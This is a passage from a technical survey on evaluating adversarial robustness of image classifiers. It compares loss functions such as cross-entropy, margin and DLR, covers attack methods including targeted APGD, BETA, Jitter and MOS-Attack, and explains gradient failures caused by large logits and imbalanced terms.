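Ranking models by their mean loss under attack can give a different order from ranking them by robust error rate, so the errors still need to be counted even though the attack already computes a loss. Le and colleagues' first theorem shows that the only loss guaranteed to give the same ranking as the robust error rate, for any data set, any budget and any pair of classifiers, is the error count itself, up to a positive scale factor and a constant that may differ between true classes.

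For example, a loss could be 3 for a correct answer on a cat picture and 5 for a wrong one, but 0 for a correct answer on a dog picture and 2 for a wrong one. An error adds 2 in either case. The attacker cannot change the true labels, so the constants (3 for cats and 0 for dogs) add the same total to every model's loss and don't affect the ranking.

The proof rules out everything else in steps:

1. A wrong answer must cost more than a right one for the same class, or the ranking would fail on a single input.
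2. All right answers for a class must cost the same. Otherwise a model with very confident right answers and a few errors could beat a model whose answers are all narrowly right.
3. All wrong answers for a class must cost the same. Otherwise a model with many cheap errors could beat one with fewer but more expensive errors.
4. The extra cost of an error must be equal across classes, or a model could gain by making more errors in the cheaper class.

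Cross-entropy fails at the second step because it keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in a right answer. The margin and the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss also fail there. DLR, which AutoAttack uses alongside cross-entropy, divides the negative margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits.

In their second theorem, Le and colleagues construct a data set and two classifiers for each of these losses and any positive budget. The first classifier has a robust error rate as close to 100% as desired and the second has a rate of zero, yet the first has the lower worst-case loss. The small example below uses the margin to show how this can happen. Each margin is the lowest that an attacker can reach on that input.

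| Classifier | Worst-case margins on 100 inputs | Mean margin | Robust error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 on one input, −0.01 on the other 99 | 0.09 | 99% |
| B | 0.05 on every input | 0.05 | 0% |

A has the higher mean margin, and so the lower margin loss, because one very safe input outweighs 99 narrow failures.

These theorems cover every conceivable classifier, including ones nobody would train, so they don't show how often the ranking goes wrong in practice. Le and colleagues looked for reversals among the nine CIFAR-10 networks they had compared on single images. On the full test set, one network had higher accuracy under attack and higher cross-entropy than the reference network, whether each image had its own budget or the images shared one.

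The hand-picked images described earlier also produce reversals under attack. The network that classified the unaltered image correctly also classified every altered version in its candidate set correctly, and for both networks the unaltered image had the highest cross-entropy of all the candidates. Ranking by worst-case loss on such an image would therefore place a network with 100% error above one with 0%.

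The full test set is better evidence, but its losses are maxima over altered images that came from a search for nearby errors. A search for high losses might have found higher values and perhaps a different order. (The same paper's method for dividing probability among such candidates belongs with shared budgets.)

Worst-case cross-entropy can also differ between any two networks just because their logits differ in scale, even if an attacker can flip the same inputs. Multiplying all of a model's logits by ten changes none of its predictions, so its robust accuracy stays the same. But the cross-entropy of the original cat picture falls from 0.35 to almost zero, and that of the second altered picture rises from 0.80 to 1.31.

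### Why the margin is still a good guide for the search

The margin can still be a good attack objective even though it fails as a ranking. An attack compares different alterations of one input to one fixed model, and the margin suits that comparison because every wrong answer has a lower margin than every right one.

Robey and colleagues prove that an input is robust, meaning no allowed change causes an error, when the lowest margin the attacker can reach is positive. If that margin is negative, the change that produces it causes an error.

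The evaluator then records a 0 or a 1 and discards the size of the margin. In the table above, this gives the correct error rates of 99% and 0%. A problem arises only when someone averages the margins themselves, because a value of 10 on one input can cancel many small failures on others.

### What calibrated losses promise

A large body of theory connects surrogate losses to error rates, but it is about training classifiers and doesn't justify ranking by loss. A loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers whose mean loss approaches the lowest possible value also approaches the lowest possible error rate. Calibration is the same requirement applied to each input separately. Without an attacker, many convex losses are consistent, including two-class cross-entropy.

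Convex losses lose this guarantee under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) give an example in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. Two equally common classes are spread evenly over the same ball, so the input carries no information about the class. The attacker can move any input to any point in the ball. The best possible error rate is 50%, which a classifier achieves by always giving the same answer.

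Now consider a classifier that predicts the class from the sign of its score, which is +0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The attacker can always move an input to a point with the wrong sign, so the error rate is 100%. Yet the worst-case cross-entropy is 0.698, close to 0.693, the lowest value any classifier can reach. Shrinking both scores towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum while the error rate stays at 100%.

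The remedy is a loss that penalises scores near zero. One example is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative margins, falls linearly to 0 at a margin of ρ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. In the example, the tiny scores have a worst-case loss of 1, while a constant score of ρ has a mean loss of 0.5. Frank and Niles-Weed prove that this loss is consistent under attack, as is a sigmoid curve shifted to the right. The unshifted sigmoid fails the consistency test because, when the two labels are equally likely, its average is 0.5 at every score, including zero.

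Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that no convex loss is calibrated for linear classifiers under attack, and proposed non-convex losses that are. But their definition of calibration was wrong because it took the lowest achievable loss over all inputs together instead of for each input separately. They also stated that calibration always implies consistency, but Awasthi and colleagues found a counterexample. In a corrigendum, Bao and colleagues rewrote the paper, withdrew that statement and found that their main results still held with minor changes.

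*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) proved that no convex margin loss can be consistent under attack and showed that a family of shifted losses is calibrated. The consistency of those shifted losses remained a conjecture until Frank and Niles-Weed proved it.

Their result allows any classifier, but real training picks from a limited family, such as linear models or networks of a given size, where less is known. *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021) cites experiments in which calibrated losses were not consistent when no classifier in the family could reach zero error under attack. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, derives bounds for the ρ-margin loss with limited families, and shows that under mild conditions, no useful bound of this kind exists for convex losses or the unshifted sigmoid.

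How much the failure of convex losses matters depends on the data. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) calls the distribution behind the known counterexample atypical. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* reports that convex losses work for a given two-class distribution if and only if the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. In the ball example it is not, because "always the first class" and "always the second class" are equally good. Bao and colleagues show that convex losses can also be calibrated if no input is almost equally likely to belong to either class. But in one of their examples with linear classifiers, 10.4% of the inputs lay close enough to the boundary for an attacker to flip with a convex loss, compared with 1.2% with a non-convex calibrated loss.

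A loss's consistency does not justify using it to rank models. The guarantee applies to classifiers whose loss approaches the minimum, and two models on a leaderboard may both be far from it. The ρ-margin loss satisfies the conditions of Le and colleagues' second theorem, so ranking models by it can be just as misleading as ranking them by cross-entropy. With ρ = 1, a classifier that is wrong on 99 inputs and right on one with a margin of at least 1 has a mean loss of 0.99, which is lower than the 0.995 of a classifier that is right on all 100 with a margin of 0.005.

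Consistency also doesn't make a loss useful to an attacker, who has one fixed classifier and searches over inputs. Once an input's margin exceeds ρ, the gradient of the ρ-margin loss is zero, so a search such as PGD has no direction to follow. The two-class cross-entropy is not consistent under attack, but its gradient is never zero and it is always highest at the input with the lowest margin.

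## Choosing the loss when each input has its own budget

If the metric is robust accuracy and each image has its own epsilon, the attacker only has to get each image misclassified, and a narrow error counts as much as a confident one. The losses commonly used for this task all push the true class's logit down and differ mainly in which other classes' logits they push up.

### What each loss rewards

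Let T be the true class's logit, S the highest logit among the wrong classes, and W the logit of one chosen wrong class. Let z₁, z₂, z₃, … be all the logits sorted from highest to lowest. The table applies each loss to the cat pictures from the opening example, where only the second alteration causes a misclassification.

| Loss to raise | Formula | Original | First alteration | Second alteration |
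|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ln(sum of all eᶻ) − T | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Margin loss | S − T | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| DLR loss | (S − T) / (z₁ − z₃) | −0.33 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Targeted margin loss, dog | W − T | −1.0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Targeted margin loss, truck | W − T | −3.0 | −2.2 | −2.1 |

Cross-entropy pushes up every rival logit in proportion to that class's probability. In the earlier ten-class output, the true class has probability 0.12 and each of the nine rivals has 0.098, so the gradient gives the true logit a weight of −0.88 and each rival logit a weight of 0.098. This spreads the upward push over nine classes, whereas the margin loss gives the true logit a weight of −1, the strongest rival 1, and the others 0. The margin loss is also positive whenever the model's answer is wrong and negative whenever it is right.

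Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither the prediction nor the DLR loss. Croce and Hein designed it this way because extreme scaling can make the gradients of the other losses round to zero. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for right answers and, ties aside, is positive only for wrong ones. However, an attacker can raise DLR without bringing the input closer to being misclassified. If the truck logit in the original picture fell from −1.0 to −3.0, DLR would rise from −0.33 to −0.20 while the margin stayed at 1.0.

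A targeted attack picks one wrong class and raises either W − T or a targeted form of DLR, (W − T) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2). Targeted DLR uses a new denominator because the original denominator would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified image whose target is the third-ranked class, so the gradient would be zero.

Attack papers often call the margin loss the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss, after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, who compared seven objectives in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. They wanted the smallest change that would produce a chosen target class, so they minimised the size of the change plus a weight c times the objective, and searched for the best c on each image. On handwritten digits with random targets, attacks using cross-entropy made changes with an average Euclidean length of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for attacks using a margin between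 logits. Both succeeded on every image, while attacks using a margin between probabilities succeeded on only 44% of images.

Carlini and Wagner rank cross-entropy as the worst loss, judging by how much the attack changes the input. They attribute this to the weight c, because no single value suited cross-entropy throughout the search. An attack with a fixed epsilon has no such weight, so their comparison is weak evidence about which loss finds the most errors within a fixed budget.

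### The best margin always finds an error, but a search may not

The main theoretical argument for the margin is Proposition 1 of Robey and colleagues, described earlier. If the largest value of W − T over all wrong classes and allowed changes is positive, the change that produces it causes an error. If that value is negative, no allowed change causes an error.

The proof holds for any classifier because it uses only the definition of an error, which is that W − T is positive for some rival. If any allowed change causes an error, the largest value of W − T over all allowed changes must also be positive.

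In the earlier example with a radius of 0.8, the change with the highest cross-entropy leaves the true class ahead by 0.2, while the change with the best margin puts a rival class ahead by 0.13.

The proposition holds without a separate search for each class. S is the largest W, so the highest point of the ordinary margin loss is an error whenever an error exists. The same is true of DLR, which has the same sign as the margin loss. But the proposition applies only to the highest point, and gradient ascent on a neural network may stop at a lower one.

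Gowal and colleagues show how this can happen even with a linear classifier. In an example like theirs, the input is a single number, which the attacker may change by any amount d between −1 and 1. W − T is −0.6 + 0.5d for class B and −0.6 − d for class C. The attacker can't make the classifier choose B, because W − T is still −0.1 at d = 1, but can make it choose C with any d below −0.6.

The margin loss uses whichever rival class has the higher score, which is B for positive d and C for negative d. A search that starts at a positive d climbs to d = 1 and stops there without finding an error. Half of all random starts fail this way, so at least one of two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. Two targeted searches, one for each rival, always succeed.

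Gowal and colleagues repeated the test on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Of the inputs that an attacker could flip, an attack using the margin loss with two restarts flipped 96.16%. The rate was 92.39% when only one wrong class was within reach. They prove that running one search per wrong class always finds the best change if the model is linear and the allowed set is convex. They offer no such guarantee for deep networks, and they constructed cases in which the ordinary search does better.

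Robey and colleagues present their proposition as extending this theorem to nonlinear models. But the theorem guarantees that the search succeeds, while the proposition only describes the point that a successful search would reach.

Their Best Targeted Attack (BETA) runs one search for each wrong class:

1. For each wrong class, start from a random allowed change.
2. Compute the gradient of W − T for that class and take a step uphill.
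3. Project the result back into the allowed set, and return to step 2 until the steps run out.
4. Compare the final values of W − T across the classes and return the change with the highest.

Targeting every wrong class separately takes more computation as the number of classes grows. With 30 steps per target, an image needs 270 gradient computations if there are ten classes and 29,970 if there are 1,000. Gowal and colleagues suggest targeting only the wrong classes with the highest logits. Croce and Hein target the top nine, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of them on ImageNet. An attack limited in this way can miss an error if the only reachable class is one it didn't target.

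### What separate searches gain

Robey and colleagues tested BETA on nine of the strongest CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, with 30 steps and one restart. The robust accuracies were only 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's, and BETA was about five times as fast. But APGD with a targeted loss and the same number of steps matched BETA on one model and beat it by up to 0.13 points on the other eight. The experiment therefore supports searching separately for each wrong class, but not choosing BETA over other attacks that do this.

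Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted searches more directly, using APGD and DLR for both. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The difference was usually under four points but reached 12.48 on one model. Part of the difference may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack ran nine searches and the untargeted attack ran five. On handwritten digits, the untargeted attack was stronger for six of nine models.

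In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) tried to get the benefit of targeted searches from a single untargeted search. The table shows robust accuracy for networks of the same design on four data sets, with 100 steps, one restart and an epsilon of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | Classes | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | DLR, then cross-entropy | Targeted DLR |
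|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 70.28% | 68.23% | 67.67% | 69.55% | 67.29% |
| SVHN | 10 | 68.27% | 66.21% | 65.11% | 67.51% | 64.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 44.06% | 39.59% | 39.00% | 43.01% | 38.81% |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 37.43% | 32.52% | 31.44% | 36.45% | 31.28% |

An attack that starts with cross-entropy and continues with DLR came within 0.4 points of the targeted attack on three of the four data sets. On CIFAR-10 it took 276 seconds, about a seventh of the targeted attack's 1,938 seconds.

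In these mixed attacks, the first loss supplies only the gradient that APGD computes before its main loop, and the second loss guides the steps after that. That one gradient can still largely determine where the search begins, because APGD's first step has size 2 × epsilon, which is enough to move any pixel value to the edge of its allowed range.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity conclude that cross-entropy suits the start of an attack and DLR suits the main search. Their results clearly support using DLR in the main search, because both attacks that did so beat both attacks that used cross-entropy there. The case for starting with cross-entropy is less certain. Starting with DLR also improved the cross-entropy search in all eight settings where they tried it, with a gain of 0.73 points on CIFAR-10, so some of the benefit may come from switching losses in either order.

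They also tested a refined version that first takes a few steps away from the model's tenth-ranked class. This lowered the CIFAR-10 figure from 67.67% to 67.44%. The simpler mixed attack saved less time on four RobustBench models, which they attacked with five restarts. It took more than half as long as the targeted attack and left robust accuracy up to 0.48 points higher.

### Does cross-entropy do worse with more classes?

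For K classes, a prediction with cross-entropy between ln 2 and ln K can be right or wrong. The upper limit rises from 2.30 for ten classes to 4.61 for 100 and 5.30 for 200, so one might expect cross-entropy's disadvantage as an attack loss to grow with the number of classes.

The results in the table fit this prediction. Robust accuracy under cross-entropy was about 2.1 points higher than under DLR on both ten-class data sets, 4.5 points higher on CIFAR-100, and 4.9 points higher on TinyImageNet. The gap between DLR and the targeted attack did not grow with the number of classes. It was 0.9 and 2.2 points with ten classes, 0.8 with 100, and 1.2 with 200. The extra difficulty with many classes therefore seems specific to cross-entropy.

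But the models with more classes were also less accurate to begin with and lost more accuracy under attack, so a weaker attack had more errors to miss. Cross-entropy achieved 88% of the targeted attack's reduction in accuracy on CIFAR-10, 87% on SVHN, 84% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on TinyImageNet, a much gentler decline. The type of budget matters too. When Al-Najjar and Jelasity limited the straight-line distance on CIFAR-10 instead of the change to each pixel value, the difference between cross-entropy and DLR shrank to about half a point.

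Results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, are mixed. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring misclassifications of robust neural networks to enhance adversarial attacks*, ran untargeted APGD with each loss on 30 models. Among the three standard losses, the margin gave the lowest robust accuracy on 20 models, cross-entropy on seven and DLR on three. The seven included both ImageNet models, where robust accuracy was about 0.25 points lower with cross-entropy than with the margin. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *MOS-Attack*, report a margin attack that was 1.2 to 2.2 points stronger than APGD with cross-entropy on three ImageNet models and slightly weaker on two. But that attack used a different search method and twice as many steps, so the loss alone may not explain its lead.

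The results are probably mixed because ln K is only the extreme case, in which the probability is spread almost evenly over all K classes. When a 1,000-class model splits nearly all the probability between two breeds of dog, it behaves much like a two-class model, for which cross-entropy and the margin agree. How much the two losses disagree depends on how many rival classes have substantial probability on the attacked images, and that number depends on the training as well as on K. Cross-entropy may also do worse than the margin because its searches stop short of the highest loss, and robust accuracy alone can't distinguish this from a disagreement between the losses.

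### Reaching more target classes

Separate searches may help because a single search tends to reach the same few wrong classes. Schwinn and colleagues found that most mistakes made by 19 robust CIFAR-10 models under APGD with DLR were between pairs such as cat and dog, car and truck, or plane and ship. On CIFAR-100, only 17% of the possible combinations of true class and wrong class occurred.

The Jitter loss is designed to make a single search explore more widely. It rescales the logits so that the largest has a fixed size, converts them to probabilities, adds random noise, and measures the Euclidean distance from the correct output (1 for the true class and 0 for the others). The noise changes at every step, so the search does not keep moving toward the same wrong class.

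Jitter produced a wider range of wrong answers than the standard losses, and it beat all of them on 29 of the 30 models. Its gain over the best competing attack was usually below one percentage point. The largest gain came on a model whose logits were unusually close together, where Jitter reduced robust accuracy to 7.60%, compared with 21.33% under DLR, the best of the standard losses. In a test of Jitter's parts on this model, rescaling caused most of the drop. Rescaling alone lowered robust accuracy under the cross-entropy attack from 52.34% to 18.29%, and adding noise later lowered it from 18.13% to 7.54%.

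Schwinn and colleagues did not compare Jitter with a targeted attack, but Croce and Hein had run one on several of the same models. The two papers' cross-entropy results for these models differ by at most 0.1 points, so comparing results across the two papers is reasonable.

| Model trained by | Jitter, one search | Targeted DLR, nine searches |
|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 60.12% | 59.54% |
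| Rice and colleagues | 54.44% | 53.43% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | 51.09% | 49.32% |
| Ding and colleagues | 47.88% | 41.74% |

Noise provides part of the benefit of separate searches with a fraction of the computation, but on the last model it still falls about six points short of them.

### Combining several losses

No single loss is best for every model, so Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) switched between losses during one PGD run in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks*. With 100 steps and no restarts, switching beat PGD with any single loss on all 25 models tested. They found that the search visited points further apart when it switched losses, which would also explain why both of Al-Najjar and Jelasity's mixed attacks did better than their main loss alone.

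Guo and colleagues designed MOS-Attack to optimise eight losses at once. It keeps a small set of altered copies of each image. For each loss, it takes the highest value among the copies, then tries to raise the lowest of those eight values. It uses smooth approximations of "highest" and "lowest" so that it can use gradients. The attack succeeds if any copy fools the model.

Across 17 models, the attack with five copies succeeded on 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more images than APGD with cross-entropy and five restarts. Its success rate was always within 0.2 percentage points of that of eight separate APGD runs, one for each loss. The losses also conflicted less than one might expect, since 61.3% of the altered CIFAR-10 images that Guo and colleagues analysed scored highly on all eight at once.

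The choice of losses mattered more than their number. On three large CIFAR-10 networks, a version with only the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses was slightly weaker than APGD with cross-entropy alone. A version with three losses from an automated search was about two points stronger, and about as strong as the version with all eight.

Three of these papers use the same CIFAR-10 network, which Wang and colleagues trained in 2023, so most of the attacks can be compared directly. Guo and colleagues report success rates instead of robust accuracy. Their cross-entropy result of 29.72% and Al-Najjar and Jelasity's robust accuracy of 70.28% add up to exactly 100%, so both papers count errors over all images. The table converts all results to robust accuracy.

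| Attack | Steps | Runs or copies per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 1 | 70.28% |
| APGD, DLR | 100 | 1 | 68.23% |
| MOS-Attack, eight losses | 50 | 1 | 67.75% |
| APGD, cross-entropy then DLR | 100 | 1 | 67.67% |
| APGD, one run for each of eight losses | 50 | 8 | 67.56% |
| MOS-Attack, eight losses | 50 | 5 | 67.51% |
| APGD, refined mixed version | 100 | 1 | 67.44% |
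| BETA | 30 | 9 | 67.37% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 30 | 9 | 67.33% |
| APGD, five runs for each of eight losses | 50 | 40 | 67.33% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 100 | 9 | 67.29% |

AutoAttack's figure for the same network is 67.31%. With a single search, the choice of loss changes the result by almost three points. When each wrong class has its own search, the choice of targeted loss hardly matters. Nine targeted searches of 30 steps do as well as 40 untargeted runs of 50 steps. An evaluator who can run only one search per image gets most of the benefit of multiple searches by mixing cross-entropy and DLR.

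### Why AutoAttack uses several attacks

On a network like this one, AutoAttack adds almost nothing to its own targeted component. Its other attacks are insurance against models on which that component fails. AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail:

- APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, in a single run.
- APGD with targeted DLR, for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
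- FAB, which treats the boundary between the true class and a target class as locally flat and looks for the smallest change that crosses it, also for nine targets.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries to the model and no gradients.

Croce and Hein measured how far each of the four attacks fell behind the best one on each model. The largest shortfall in robust accuracy was just under 12 points for targeted DLR, 59 for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for cross-entropy. Cross-entropy's largest shortfall was on a CIFAR-10 model that it left with a robust accuracy of 89.48%, while targeted DLR reduced it to zero. Targeted DLR fell furthest behind on a model that it left at 32.34%, compared with 20.44% for Square Attack and 18.50% for the four attacks together. FAB broke no images on that model.

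Even attacks of similar strength can break different images. On another model, targeted DLR reduced robust accuracy to 33.61%, FAB to 31.19%, and the combination to 29.35%. Such gains from combining attacks mostly occur on unusual defences. On a typical adversarially trained model, adding the other three attacks to targeted DLR lowered robust accuracy only from 59.54% to 59.53%.

Croce and Hein kept cross-entropy in the group, although it looks like the weakest member, partly because it worked best on classifiers with a random component. On one of these, it reduced accuracy to 11.69%, compared with 15.88% for DLR.

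Evaluators sometimes reduce the set of attacks to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB as too weak to matter for the models it tests, cuts the steps from 100 to 40, and uses a quarter of the test images. The paper notes that some borderline images survive the attacks as a result. Leaving out FAB is reasonable for ordinary adversarially trained models but riskier for a new kind of defence, since FAB was the strongest single attack on several of the models Croce and Hein tested.

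Combining attacks does not help if they all target the wrong outcome, as the attacks in AutoAttack do against the dummy-class defence that Yu and colleagues studied.

### Should training use the same objective?

Robey and colleagues also trained networks on the images that BETA produces, still updating the networks to minimise cross-entropy. They were mainly interested in robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls. The table gives the lowest robust accuracy under any of their five test attacks, for both the checkpoint that did best on held-out data and the last checkpoint. MART is a form of adversarial training that emphasises misclassified examples.

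| Attack used in training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| MART, 10 steps | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA training almost eliminated the late decline, but at the best checkpoint the ten-step version was between PGD and MART. The 20-step version was slightly ahead of both, but it used twice as many steps. BETA also runs nine searches per image on CIFAR-10, so its ten-step version takes about 90 gradient computations to produce each training image, compared with ten for PGD. Stopping PGD training early also avoids the decline, with far less computation.

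Robey and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to using cross-entropy in the attack. Their comparison does not isolate that cause, because switching from PGD to BETA changes both the loss and the number of searches. Training with nine targeted cross-entropy searches per image would help separate their effects.

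## Telling a wrong objective from a failed search

An attack that fails on a vulnerable model has a wrong objective, a failed search, or both. The objective is wrong if the loss is highest at an input the model still classifies correctly. The search has failed if some misclassified input has a higher loss than any point the search reached. Changing the loss also changes the path of the search, so a drop in accuracy under a new loss doesn't show which fault the original attack had.

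If a second attack finds an error that the first one missed, it usually helps to compare the first attack's loss at that error with its loss at the point where the first attack ended. If the loss is higher at the error, the search failed, because a better point was available. If it is lower, the objective ranks a correct prediction above an error. In the earlier example with a radius of 0.8, the cross-entropy is 0.920 at the error and 0.970 at the end of a perfect search, so the objective is wrong.

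A search can also fail when its objective is sound, and the simplest cause is arithmetic.

### Large logits can erase the gradient

Suppose a classifier gives a cat picture logits of 4.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog and −1.0 for truck, which works out to a 95% probability for cat. Multiplying all the classifier's logits by 100 doesn't change its robustness, but it stops cross-entropy from working as an attack loss.

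The table shows the weight that the cross-entropy gradient gives each logit (p − 1 for the true class, p for the others), both in exact arithmetic and as stored in the usual 32-bit single precision.

| Scale | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Exact weight of dog | Stored weight of cat | Stored weight of dog | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 1, −1 | 0.047 | −0.054 | 0.047 | −0.6 |
| 10 | 40, 10, −10 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 | 9.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | −0.6 |
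| 100 | 400, 100, −100 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹³¹ | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |

Just below 1, single-precision numbers are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. At a scale of 10, the cat probability therefore rounds to exactly 1 and its weight to 0, so the attack still pushes the dog logit up but no longer pushes the cat logit down. At a scale of 100, the dog weight also rounds to 0 because it is far below the smallest positive number the format can hold, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵.

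PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component, so even a tiny gradient can move the image, but a gradient of exactly zero leaves it unchanged. DLR avoids this problem because the scale of the logits cancels out of its ratio. The margin loss grows with the scale, but it contains no exponentials, so its gradient stays usable unless the scaling is extreme.

Yu and Xu (2023) calculated how large the gap between the top two logits must be for the whole gradient to vanish in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*. The threshold is about 16.6 in 16-bit half precision, 103 in single precision and 744 in 64-bit double precision.

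Scaling up the logits can make a search fail, but it can also correct a wrong objective. In exact arithmetic, a larger scale makes cross-entropy a better objective because the strongest rival dominates the others. In the radius-0.8 example, multiplying the logits by ten changes the loss from 0.970 to 0.24 at the correct prediction and from 0.920 to 1.55 at the error, so the correct prediction no longer has the highest loss.

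Logits this large can arise without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary classifiers to decide whether a bubble on a ballot is filled or blank. For one image, a ResNet-20 produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and the probability of the wrong class, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, was computed as zero. A similar image with logits of 18.5 and −18.1 still had a usable gradient. On one version of this network, the gradient was zero at the first step of PGD for all 1,000 bubble images they tested.

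Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, found a milder form of this problem in ordinary image classifiers. Many images that survived an attack had a loss below 10⁻⁸. They attacked these images again, using cross-entropy to push each one towards its second most likely class. If "cat" has all the probability and "dog" is second, that loss gives the dog logit a weight of 1 and the cat logit a weight of −1, however large the logits are. On one small CIFAR-10 network with an epsilon of 4/255, the change lowered accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10% with the same total number of runs.

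### How much does rounding explain?

As a remedy, Yu and Xu divide all the logits by the current gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy, and they treat that gap as a constant when computing the gradient. A correctly classified image then has a rescaled margin of 1, whatever the model's original scale. They tested this loss with 100 steps of PGD, and the table shows how much the results varied across three of their CIFAR-10 models. Each model is listed by its training method, and the last column gives the lowest figure on RobustBench.

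| Model | No attack | Cross-entropy | Margin loss | DLR | Rescaled cross-entropy | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 81.30% | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 85.14% | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |

The first model is a clear case of vanishing gradients. The gap between its top two logits is in the thousands, and attacking it with cross-entropy barely reduces its accuracy. Croce and Hein had already found that almost every entry of its gradient was zero and that dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD with cross-entropy far more effective.

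Rounding is a less convincing explanation for the other two, whose gaps on unaltered images are below 10. Yu and Xu argue that rounding errors become relatively larger as an image approaches the decision boundary, where they saw cross-entropy attacks stall with a small positive margin. But when they attacked the TRADES model in half, single and double precision, PGD's result hardly changed. Rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller in double precision than in single, so double precision should have prevented the stall if rounding had caused it.

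Rescaling also changes the objective, which may explain these gains better. For the confident cat picture above, dividing the logits by 3 raises the weight of truck from 0.006 to 0.12, so the attack pushes on several rivals. For the first altered picture in the opening example, with logits of 1.4, 1.3 and −0.8, dividing by 0.1 lowers the weight of truck from 0.055 to almost zero. The rescaled loss therefore spreads its weight over several rivals at first and concentrates on the strongest one near the boundary, much like Al-Najjar and Jelasity's attack, which starts with cross-entropy and then uses DLR.

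Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks with CE Loss*, derive the best scale instead of fixing the rescaled gap at 1. They analyze targeted and untargeted attacks separately, each before and after the attack succeeds. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, they bound the relative error by the largest possible rounding error divided by the size of the gradient's main term, so the best scale makes that term as large as possible.

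With two classes and a rescaled gap of t, the term is proportional to t / (1 + eᵗ), which is highest at t = 1.28. It is only 3.5% larger there than at t = 1, so moving the gap from 1 to 1.28 would gain little. In their experiments, recomputing the scale at every step lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.19 points compared with a fixed scale, and raised it slightly on both ImageNet models.

### When the gradient points away from the error

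The margin loss raises the strongest rival's logit and lowers the true class's logit, and these two aims can require conflicting changes. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how one term can have a much steeper slope than the other and lead the search the wrong way.

In an example modelled on theirs, the input is a single number that starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −2 and 2. Both logits change linearly between the rows of the table.

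| Input | True class's logit | Rival's logit | Margin loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 0.3 | wrong |
| −0.5 | 2.5 | 1.45 | −1.05 | right |
| 0 (start) | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | right |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.55 | −0.95 | right |
| 2 | 1.5 | −0.8 | −2.3 | right |

At the start, moving right lowers the true logit at a rate of 1 and the rival logit at a rate of 0.9, so the margin loss rises slowly in that direction. The search stalls at 0.5 because the true logit stops falling there while the rival logit keeps falling. An attack that only raises the rival logit moves left instead and finds the error at −2. The margin loss is higher at that error than at 0.5, so the objective was right and the search failed. Cross-entropy would not have helped, because with two classes it slopes the same way as the margin loss.

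In each restart, Ma and colleagues' attack optimizes one of the margin loss's two terms for the first 20 steps and the full loss for the remaining 80. The term alternates between restarts. They tested the attack on 17 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models. On six, it reduced robust accuracy to more than two percentage points below the level reached by the best of four other untargeted attacks. A model trained by adversarial interpolation had the highest robust accuracy of all 17 under PGD, at 73.05%, but ranked tenth under the new attack, at 45.07%.

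Searching for each wrong class separately removes much of this problem. Targeted DLR reduced the same model's accuracy to 37.53%, and a targeted version of the new attack reduced it to 37.54%.

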